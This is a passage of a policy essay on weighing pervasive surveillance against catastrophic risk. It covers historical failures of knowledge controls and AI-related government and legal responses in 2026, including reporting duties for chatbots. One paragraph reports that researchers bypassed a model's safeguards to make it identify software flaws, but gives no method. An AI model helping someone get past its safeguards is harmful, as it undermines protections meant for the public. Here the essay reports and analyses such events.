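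They are also much cheaper than the High-tech Panopticon, which would cost $1.12 trillion a year at Bostrom's assumed price. In 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years on pandemic preparedness, including faster vaccines and better detection. Congress did not fund most of it.

That failure illustrates a problem discussed in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024), which is how a civilization can supply enough safety as its technology grows more powerful. Markets supply safety when the buyer benefits from it, so airlines and car makers have a commercial reason to prevent crashes. A company that cleans the air in its offices protects its own staff but also strangers who will never pay for it, so it buys less air cleaning than society needs. It is even harder to fund a vaccine factory that stands idle until an emergency.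 Defence can therefore fall short even if it is technically possible and much cheaper than surveillance.

### Where defence may be impossible

Amodei supports early detection, cleaner air and faster vaccines, but expects limited help from them. A pathogen spreads by itself, whereas people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment across whole populations, and most of the damage may be done before they finish. He thinks better technology could eventually shift the balance towards defence, but until then he would rely mainly on prevention.

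Clean-air systems partly answer him because they require no response if people install them beforehand. They would do little against mirror bacteria, which might grow in soil and water as well as in people, because filtering the air in schools and offices would not protect crops or forests. Natural enzymes might be unable to break these bacteria down, and Amodei notes that in the worst case the bacteria could crowd out all other life.

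Nielsen calls the hardest cases "dominant" recipes for ruin, meaning methods of mass destruction that remain extremely difficult to defend against no matter what else people invent. His purest example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he finds logically possible but implausible. He takes self-replicating machines that spread like a weed more seriously, because life has already transformed the planet at least once. He sees little protection against such a recipe except suppressing the research that leads to it.

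Bostrom suggests that there might never be an affordable way to protect cities from nuclear explosions, so nuclear weapons that were easy to make would leave the world permanently vulnerable. Spreading people out and storing food can still reduce the number of deaths, but abandoning cities would itself cause much of the harm that the attacks would.

Whether a society can rely on defence therefore depends on the weapon, which nobody can know in advance. If the weapon is a virus resembling known ones, cleaner air and faster vaccines could turn a catastrophe into a serious epidemic. If it comes from a dominant recipe, money spent on defence would be wasted, and society would have to rely on some other control.

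### The break-even test

However good the guards and defences are, they will leave some risk. Pervasive surveillance might reduce it further but would add a risk of its own, so a society has to weigh the reduction against the added risk.

Suppose that over the next century pervasive surveillance would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 2 per cent but raise the chance of lasting tyranny from 5 to 15 per cent. Let C stand for how bad the catastrophe would be and T for how bad the tyranny would be, on the same scale. Surveillance removes 8 percentage points of one risk and adds 10 of the other, so it pays only if

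0.08 × C > 0.10 × T

which means that the catastrophe must be more than 1.25 times as bad as the tyranny. The calculation leaves out the harm that surveillance does even without a tyrant, such as self-censorship, wrongful arrests and the expense. Including it would raise the threshold.

The table shows how the threshold moves if one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Fall in risk of catastrophe | Rise in risk of lasting tyranny | Catastrophe must be worse by a factor of |
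|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 8 points | 10 points | 1.25 |
| Half of the added tyrannies soon end | 8 points | 5 points | 0.63 |
| Even chance that a black ball exists | 4 points | 10 points | 2.5 |
| One in ten chance that a black ball exists | 0.8 points | 10 points | 12.5 |
| Other defences have already cut the risk from 10 to 4 per cent | 3.2 points | 10 points | 3.1 |
| Surveillance stops only half of all attackers | 0.8 points | 10 points | 12.5 |

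The last row uses Bostrom's reasoning that halving the number of attackers cuts the risk by only about 8 per cent. Surveillance that misses half of all attackers would therefore not be worthwhile, because it could still bring most of the risk of tyranny. The row on other defences shows that the order of measures also matters, because each improvement in DNA screening or vaccines leaves less for surveillance to prevent without making surveillance any less dangerous.

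If the 10 per cent chance of catastrophe assumes that a black ball exists, it has to be multiplied by the probability that one does. If the figure already includes that probability, discounting it again would make surveillance look worse than it is. The risk of tyranny needs no such discount, because a surveillance system can be abused whether or not a black ball exists.

### Extinction, deaths and years of tyranny

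If the catastrophe is human extinction and future generations count, C is enormous. T is also enormous if the tyranny would last as long as humanity, so a slight reduction in the risk of extinction may not be enough to justify surveillance. Suppose life under permanent tyranny has a fraction q of the value of life in freedom. Extinction loses the whole value of the future and tyranny loses 1 − q of it, so C/T is 1/(1 − q). With the original figures, surveillance is worthwhile if q is more than 0.2. Anyone who thinks a permanently unfree life keeps more than a fifth of its value should accept surveillance, and anyone who thinks such a life is worse than none should refuse it.

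Bostrom's threshold for devastation is much lower than extinction. Killing 15 per cent of today's population would mean 1.2 billion deaths, or 48 billion lost years of life if each victim would have lived another 40 years. A worldwide tyranny lasting 50 years would affect 400 billion years of life. With the original figures, surveillance is then worthwhile only if tyranny makes each of those years less than about 10 per cent worse. The limit would be 48 per cent for a ten-year tyranny and about 1 per cent for a 500-year one. This calculation leaves out the suffering of survivors and the chance that civilization never recovers, both of which favour surveillance.

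The verdict depends heavily on whether people could end the tyranny. The surveillance system would make a new dictatorship harder to remove than those that fell in 1989, so it might not end within decades as they did. It would be inconsistent to assume that the system could catch nearly every lone attacker but that people could still organise against it.

### Living with the remaining risk

Societies already tolerate large dangers when prevention would be too burdensome. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, and governments could save most of them with a very low speed limit. The comparison has limits because road deaths are spread over time and a society recovers from each one. A single disaster with the same average death toll could do far more harm by destroying the institutions people need to recover.

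A better argument for waiting is that a government can build a surveillance system later if the evidence of danger grows, whereas a government that builds one now may never let its successors take it down. Waiting also gives governments time to learn how much AI helps attackers and how well defences work. Bostrom replies that a warning may come only hours before the attack. This reply is strong if the black ball is a simple recipe that anyone can use at once, but weak if an attack takes months of skilled laboratory work.

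The remaining risk may also be smaller than the number of dangerous people suggests. Amodei observes that people capable of a biological attack have usually had long training, stable careers and much to lose, so few people have both the ability and the motive. The American anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, seem to have been an exception, sent by a biodefence researcher. Amodei adds that biological attacks may not appeal much to violent loners, who would risk infecting themselves and would have to keep working for months.

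He nevertheless considers this "very flimsy protection". AI could give a loner the ability that used to come only with training, and terrorists with a cause have been very patient. He doubts an attack would follow as soon as it became possible, but he thinks there is a serious risk of one across millions of people and several years.

Toleration becomes harder to defend the longer it lasts. A yearly risk of 0.1 per cent adds up to about 10 per cent over a century, and a yearly risk of 1 per cent adds up to 63 per cent. A society might reasonably accept a yearly risk of 1 per cent for five years, or about 5 per cent in total, while it improves its vaccines and ventilation, but not for ever. If defences never improved, the yearly risk would stay the same and society would face the same choice each year.

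A society that accepts a risk also exposes other societies to it. A pandemic that begins in a country with lax controls kills people in countries that voted for strict ones. Bostrom makes this argument against states that refuse surveillance, but it applies equally to states that refuse to screen DNA orders or report outbreaks, and those duties burden citizens far less than surveillance does.

Nielsen quotes a 1955 essay in which the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether humanity could survive technology. Von Neumann expected no general cure, because the same techniques are both useful and dangerous, and he wrote that "the only safety possible is relative". He put his hope in a long series of small, correct decisions. Screening DNA orders, cleaning indoor air and shortening the wait for a vaccine are decisions of that kind, and a government can reverse any of them that proves to be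 a mistake.

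## What societies have done when controls failed

Von Neumann's advice concerns how governments should act, but the best evidence on whether they will turn to surveillance when other controls fail is historical. Bostrom thinks governments could drift into it gradually, adopt it in a crash programme after a shock, or take no action at all. He thinks the trend towards stronger monitoring is clearest in the physical world, and he is less sure about it online because encryption and anonymity tools are spreading.

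### Four failures and what followed

In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies needed a licence to export it. As a result, most exported products were weak enough for intelligence agencies to break. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program with much stronger encryption, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and closed the case in 1996 without charges. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, which anyone could mail overseas.

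As the ban weakened, the government tried to keep its access another way. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but leave a copy of every key with federal agencies, so that police with legal authority could listen. Hardly anyone bought it, and in 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could get round the key-copying feature. The government soon gave up on the chip, and in January 2000 it dropped most of the export limits.

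As public controls loosened, police and intelligence agencies found other ways to monitor communications. A 1994 law required phone companies to build wiretapping capability into their networks. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a project that included covertly weakening commercial encryption.

Nuclear secrecy failed more dramatically. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the freelance writer Howard Morland had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked it, reasoning that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Six months later a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published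 the article.

Governments responded by controlling fissile material, as they had already begun to do, rather than by monitoring everyone who might have read the published information. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had brought international inspections of civilian nuclear plants from 1970, and the main exporting countries had agreed on common rules after India's test in 1974. When inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, governments negotiated wider inspection powers. These covered more sites and more kinds of nuclear work, but they still applied to states and their facilities. Congress never repealed the secrecy law, so the knowledge ban remained in force after its most famous failure.

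The US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 is the standard example of a crash programme. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act within 45 days, by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate, and the NSA began collecting the phone records described earlier. The Pentagon also started Total Information Awareness, a research programme meant to search huge collections of personal records for signs of terrorism. Congress cut off its funds in 2003, although some of the research continued in other agencies.

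The phone-records programme lasted longer, partly because the public knew little about it. In 2015, two years after Snowden's leak, Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies. The legal provision behind it lapsed in 2020. But in 2024 Congress renewed a separate power to collect foreigners' communications from American companies, which also picks up messages that Americans send to those foreigners.

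Japan's experience with Aum Shinrikyo comes closest to the danger Bostrom describes, because a private group made a chemical weapon and used it on the Tokyo subway. Parliament banned the production and possession of sarin within weeks of the 1995 attack. In 1997 an official commission refused to dissolve the cult under a law against subversion. Two years later parliament allowed the authorities to monitor groups that had committed indiscriminate mass murder. The security agency has since inspected the premises of the cult's successors, which have roughly 1,600 members, and the government has repeatedly renewed the monitoring.

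| Case | What failed | What the government did next | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, 1990s | Export limits on software | Tried to keep copies of keys, then loosened controls | Yes, but agencies found other ways to listen |
| Hydrogen bomb article, 1979 | A court order against publication | Relied on guarding materials and inspecting plants | Yes, with stronger inspections after 1991 |
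| September 2001 | Airport security and intelligence work | Collected data on nearly everyone's calls | Partly; Congress ended bulk phone records after 14 years |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1995 | Policing of a known cult | Banned sarin and monitored one organisation | Yes |

These four cases can't prove much. They aren't a random sample, in two of them no knowledge ban had failed, and in none could one person have killed millions. Even a random sample of four would be weak evidence, because if half of all such failures led to pervasive surveillance, there would still be about a one in sixteen chance that the sample included no example of it. Any surveillance that is still secret is also missing from the record.

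These cases suggest a pattern that fits Bostrom's reasoning about materials. Governments focused on guarding a scarce substance or watching a known group when they could. The broadest surveillance followed the September 11 attacks, which the authorities could not have stopped by restricting any rare material because the hijackers used knives and airliners.

### One crisis at a time

In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht expects states to control AI even though they failed to control encryption. He argues that states have always absorbed technologies that threatened their monopoly on violence, and that encryption escaped because it was too elusive. AI is easier to control because it depends on large data centres, volatile investment and the government's goodwill. He also thinks that control could sustain itself, because a government could use the most advanced AI to monitor developers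 who were catching up, as well as the production and use of chips.

In Leicht's account, nobody has to plan any of this. An incident alarms an official, perhaps one with no background in technology, who imposes a sweeping restriction. Industry and commentators protest, and the government softens the restriction but keeps part of it. Then another official becomes alarmed about something else, such as model theft or attacks on small banks. Leicht expects that companies will eventually need permission to host, release or export models, and that they will often be refused.

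He calls his attitude "optimistic fatalism". He thinks the risks are real enough that governments will act whatever anyone says, but that people can still influence who holds the power. He wants Congress to legislate soon, civilian agencies to stay involved so that intelligence agencies don't take over, and outside evaluators to become better at testing models than the government is. He sees the PATRIOT Act as a warning against waiting, because legislators who act in a rush tend to hand power to the executive.

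### Checking the ratchet

His main evidence is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order's history fits the pattern. Trump had called off an earlier signing at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the government's early access to new models was cut from 90 days in earlier drafts to 30 in the signed version.

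The text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), confirms part of his description. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models", and the government tests their hacking abilities through a classified process. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners.

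But participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* likewise describes voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing. Leicht overstates the text when he writes that the government gets four weeks to decide "on whether to release them". His better point is that officials who see a model first can raise an alarm or slow the tests, whatever the order formally allows. The designation also covers only hacking, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

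Ten days after the signing, on 12 June, the government used a much stronger power, an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to switch both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. Leicht writes that the government took Fable 5 off the market altogether, which describes the directive's effect but not its terms.

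The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down. It also wrote that the directive gave no specific details, so outsiders have mainly the company's account.

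The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. Anthropic had added a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. Mythos 5 was restored only for American organisations that the government had approved on 26 June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described an "ad hoc regulatory environment" in which the government's role was still unsettled.

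Some of the restriction outlasted the crisis, as Leicht would predict. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance national-security capabilities, staff to help test them, and notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. These promises are voluntary, but Anthropic has a strong reason to keep them after losing its best product for 18 days. Leicht also writes that the government stopped Anthropic from widening access to its trusted-partner programme and told OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic's post confirms that the company was still coordinating wider access with the government, but does not mention OpenAI's release.

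Almost all of these measures restrict who may use a model rather than monitoring what people do with it. A ban on foreigners requires a company to know its customers' nationality but not to read their conversations. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to consider whether they need controls to establish customers' nationality.

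Restrictions on access can still lead to monitoring of users. Anthropic said it introduced its 30-day retention rule for Fable to study and stop jailbreaks. In effect, the company offered closer monitoring as a reason the public could safely have the model. If a government accepts that reasoning, each more capable model could come with more record-keeping. So far, the government has not required these records, and Anthropic promised to share patterns of misuse, not whole conversations.

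Leicht worries mostly about a state that grows too strong, but Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier worry equally about one that grows too weak. Their paper, *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), starts from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are both strong enough to check each other. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, could push a country out of the corridor on either side.

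Bullock, Hammond and Krier describe two dangers. The first is the "despotic Leviathan", a state that uses AI for surveillance and control. Here they pay particular attention to officials' discretion. If software takes over decisions that civil servants used to make, a government no longer needs the cooperation of people who might object. The second is the "absent Leviathan", in which private groups with powerful AI outgrow a state that can no longer enforce its laws or keep its citizens' trust. They recommend technical safeguards, institutions that automate work but keep meaningful human oversight, and rules that can adapt.

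Their paper is theoretical and gives no probability for either outcome, but it identifies a gap in the forecast of surveillance. A state has to be fairly strong to monitor nearly everyone. If dangerous knowledge spreads faster than the state can adapt, the result may be disorder instead, much like Bostrom's pessimistic version of the easy-nukes story. Surveillance could still follow, since a public that has lived through disorder may welcome a despot.

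### The warning that OpenAI did not pass on

The strongest pressure to monitor AI users in 2026 came from a school shooting. On 10 February an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for discussions of gun violence. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* reports the province's allegations that reviewers who read the chats concluded she posed a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities, but that the company's leadership decided the case did not meet its threshold for reporting a "credible and imminent" threat. According to the article, OpenAI closed the account, but she kept using ChatGPT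 through a second one. paNOW reported that OpenAI said at the time that it had not identified credible or imminent planning.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police. Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims sued the company in California that month (CityNews, *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California*, 2026), and by early September students and staff had filed another 30 lawsuits (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia sued on 21 September. It wants OpenAI to help pay for a new school and says one phone call to the police could have prevented the shooting (Narcity, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*).

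No court has tested that claim. Eight months passed between the flag and the attack, and what the police could have done would have depended on what the messages contained. The province has asked to see them, but OpenAI has given them only to the police. The case does show that monitoring software can pick out a future killer, which people often doubt. If the complaint is right, the reviewers did too. The failure came when the company decided whether to act, and better classifiers would not have changed that decision.

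### Duties to report

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa within two weeks of the shooting. 620 CKRM quoted the justice minister, Sean Fraser, as saying the government needed to understand "what conversations are taking place that law enforcement is currently blind to". Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, warned that reporting every suspicion was "just not workable", according to The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). The Logic noted that chatbots hold much more intimate material than the social media posts covered by earlier Canadian proposals.

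The Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) on 10 June 2026. The bill would require chatbot operators to reduce the risk of harmful content, intervene in crises and submit safety plans to a new commission. They would also have to disclose their criteria and procedures for notifying the police, a requirement that JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) describes as a direct response to Tumbler Ridge. The bill would not require them to notify anyone, and British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, objected to that omission on 11 June (Fraser Valley Today, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). The Government of British Columbia (2026) has asked for a national threshold for reporting credible threats.

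Bill C-34 also contains a section headed "Proactive search of content not required". *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, by the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, nevertheless argues that vague duties, backed by penalties of up to 3 per cent of global revenue, will push companies to read and report more chats. The Justice Centre is a campaign group, but the incentive it describes is plausible. In early November a parliamentary committee was preparing to hold hearings. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, by the law professor Michael Geist (2026), criticised the government for leaving dozens of key issues to future regulations.

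American states have concentrated on children. California's new law requires operators of companion chatbots to notify parents in certain cases when a child threatens self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Colorado will require companies to report how often their chatbots flag suicidal behaviour, according to EIN Presswire's *Signed! AI Chatbot Protections Bill*. New York requires companies to check users' ages and then delete the information used, according to Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law*. None of the three laws, as these reports describe them, creates a general duty to tell the police about threats of violence.

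An older American law suggests how a duty to report threats might work. It requires internet companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but does not require them to look for it. If it did, courts could treat the companies as agents of the state, and the constitutional limits on government searches would apply. Many companies search voluntarily, and the national clearinghouse received more than 20 million reports in 2024. A duty to report threats could therefore lead to a great deal of monitoring even if the law never mentioned it.

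Threats are also harder to recognise than known images of abuse. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Any duty to report would need a threshold high enough to exclude nearly all of them, and OpenAI says it was applying a high threshold when it decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge account. The legal scholar Matthew Trail, quoted in the AZB, doubts that companies should collect more personal data to predict crimes.

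A duty to report can also do harm. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that therapists must act to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten, and many states adopted similar rules. In a 2014 study the economist Griffin Edwards compared states over time and estimated that mandatory duties to warn had raised homicides by about 5 per cent, perhaps because patients hid violent thoughts or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is a single study, but people who use chatbots could also hide violent thoughts, and they can move to a model that nobody monitors.

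### Catastrophe or ordinary violence

In the measures of 2026, the pressure to monitor users has come mostly from concern about harms other than catastrophe.

| Measure | Main concern | Effect on users' privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking | None directly |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Hacking | Pressure to check nationality |
| Anthropic's 30-day retention for its strongest models | Jailbreaks and serious misuse | The company keeps all inputs and outputs |
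| Canada's Bill C-34 (proposed) | Violence, hatred and harm to children | Companies disclose when they would tell the police |
| California's chatbot law | Self-harm by children | Parents learn of some conversations |
| Colorado's chatbot law | Suicide and harm to children | Companies publish or file counts of flagged behaviour |

Most of the monitoring responds to harms that existed long before AI. Anthropic's retention rule is the clearest exception, since it was introduced alongside models with more dangerous capabilities and covers everyone who uses them. Bill C-34 defines seven kinds of harmful content, and only terrorism content is closely related to mass destruction, because it includes offering training or skills for an attack. The Florida arrest and the other police reports also concern harms that predate AI.

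Liability strengthens this pressure. OpenAI faces 38 lawsuits in the United States over a warning that it did not pass on. A company that reports a joke or a diary entry exposes the user to a police visit but faces little penalty, particularly if its privacy policy allows disclosure. Companies will therefore tend to report more than someone weighing the risks impartially would want. A court could change that by awarding damages to someone a company had wrongly reported, but the families' lawsuits against OpenAI are much further along.

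Monitoring of AI use is growing, but mostly for reasons other than the failure of knowledge bans. This looks more like Bostrom's gradual drift than his crash programme. Companies already have reviewers, stored conversations and police contacts for dealing with ordinary crime, so a government frightened by a biological attack could extend this monitoring quickly. It would still cover only people who use monitored services. The drift could also stop there, because a company that wants to avoid lawsuits over its own chatbot has no reason to care about a model running on someone's home computer.

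### What pushes the other way

Privacy law has blocked or weakened several broad surveillance proposals. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that could have required messaging services to scan private messages for child sexual abuse. After arguing for more than three years, member states agreed in November 2025 on a negotiating position without compulsory scanning. Governments could not agree to search everyone's messages even for one of the most widely condemned crimes.

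Canada is having a similar argument over Bill C-22, which would require electronic service providers to build the technical means for the police and intelligence service to obtain communications, and to keep metadata (records of who contacted whom and when) for up to six months. A Senate committee amended the bill on 25 November to strengthen its privacy safeguards (Bronskill, 2026, *Senate committee makes amendments to Liberal government's 'lawful access' bill*). One amendment recognises the security risks of weakening encryption, according to Head Topics' *Senate committee amends Liberal lawful access bill C-22 to strengthen privacy safeguards*. The House of Commons can still reject the changes.

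Courts can undo surveillance laws, but doing so takes years. After the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, the European Union required phone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The EU's highest court struck the law down in 2014, eight years after its adoption, but several countries kept their own versions. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. Courts might extend that reasoning to chatbot conversations, which can reveal at least as much.

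Courts are also among the main users of stored conversations. According to TechRadar, a Washington Post investigation found at least a dozen court cases citing chatbot logs as evidence. A judge who protects users from warrantless searches may still admit their chats when the police follow the rules.

Local models also limit monitoring, because nobody keeps records of their use that a company or court could produce. The new laws mostly do not cover them. Bill C-34, for example, defines a chatbot service as one that communicates over the internet and is publicly accessible through a website or application, which excludes a model that someone runs privately on a home computer. Legislators can tolerate this gap while they are mainly concerned with children and ordinary threats, but they could not if they were trying to stop a pandemic.

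Public opinion depends heavily on how recent the last attack was. Shortly after 11 September 2001, 55 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that ordinary people would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. By 2011, only 40 per cent said so. In July 2013, just after Snowden's revelations, 47 per cent were more worried that anti-terrorism policies had gone too far in restricting civil liberties, and 35 per cent that they had not gone far enough to protect the country. In December 2015, after the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, 28 per cent were more worried that the policies had gone too far, and 56 per cent that they had not gone far enough.

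These polls asked about terrorism, and opinions on AI companies may differ. The DuckDuckGo survey described earlier measured whether people knew that the police could obtain their chats, not whether they objected. Pew's figures suggest that support for surveillance rises within weeks of an attack and fades over years. Governments pass surveillance laws while support is rising, and opponents can't repeal them until it declines.
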